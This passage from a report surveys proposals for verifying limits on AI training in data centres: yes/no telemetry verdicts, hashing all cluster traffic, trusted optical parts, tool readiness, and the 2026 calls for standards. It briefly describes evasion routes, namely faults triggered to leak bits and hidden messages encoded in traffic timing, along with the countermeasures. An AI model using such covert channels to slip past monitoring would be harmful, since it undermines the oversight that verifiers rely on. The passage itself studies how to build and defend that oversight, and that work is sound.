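Analysing the readings inside the data centre and releasing only whether they match the declaration would limit exposure. Some warhead-verification devices limit what they reveal in the same way. One yes-or-no verdict a day comes to 90 bits per chip over 90 days. An operator would still have to watch for deliberate misuse. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that someone could trigger a fault to send the verifier one bit, so it proposes agreeing on how many faults may occur before they raise suspicion.

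Both sides would also have to trust the device that produces the verdict. The draft says that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It therefore has each side use its own processors to check the other's results. The only parts both sides would need to trust are simple optical ones, such as those that split a light signal or make it travel one way.

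*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies a similar idea to all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables hash this data, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. A protected facility then checks whether that data complies with the rules. A second device removes hidden messages that hashing can't catch, such as those encoded in the traffic's timing. The aim is to make it infeasible to move the results of undeclared work out through the monitored cables.

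Hashes also help with deciding how long to keep the data. The verifier benefits from long storage, because better software might expose a trick years later. The operator would rather no rival held the data. If the operator stores the data and the verifier stores only the hashes, the verifier can still have old records checked.

A verdict alone, though, doesn't show whether a new model, a broken fan or hidden training caused the mismatch, so the parties would need to release more information after an alarm. The War on the Rocks article argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed, but concedes that whether this can work against a nation-state "remains conjecture".

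### How ready are the tools?

In 2026, researchers were more optimistic about detecting training than about deploying the detectors. Rahman and Tajdari call telemetry monitoring viable if the hardware protects the readings, and conclude that the main problem is now hardware security. Kimpson writes only that declarations combined with outside sensors "might offer a practical route". In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and cautions that some aren't ready to use.

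AI Frontiers' claim that a slowdown can start whenever politicians are ready seems to contradict this caution, but it relies heavily on inspectors and company records, which other industries already use, rather than on current probes or signed telemetry. Governments could start with those methods while engineers develop the sensors. Similarly, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says low-sensitivity computing can be verified today on a limited scale, using security features in recent NVIDIA chips, but expects that verifying highly sensitive work will require serious investment.

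In July 2026, employees of AI companies called on the US government to help create the option of slowing AI development. Their statement, which Jack Clark reproduced in his newsletter, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. IFP, a US think tank, says more than 1,300 people signed it. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. These are calls for preparation, and no government official appears to have publicly assessed whether telemetry checks are ready.

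The research community is growing but still poorly coordinated. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems, with analogue sensors among the topics. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an account of another workshop, says the field has lacked people who meet and agree on what to do next and who should do it.

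Standards are missing as well. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne says that much of the technology more or less exists, but governments can't mandate it or reach agreements about it until precise standards define it. A telemetry standard would have to specify how accurate the sensors must be and how many false alarms the parties will accept.
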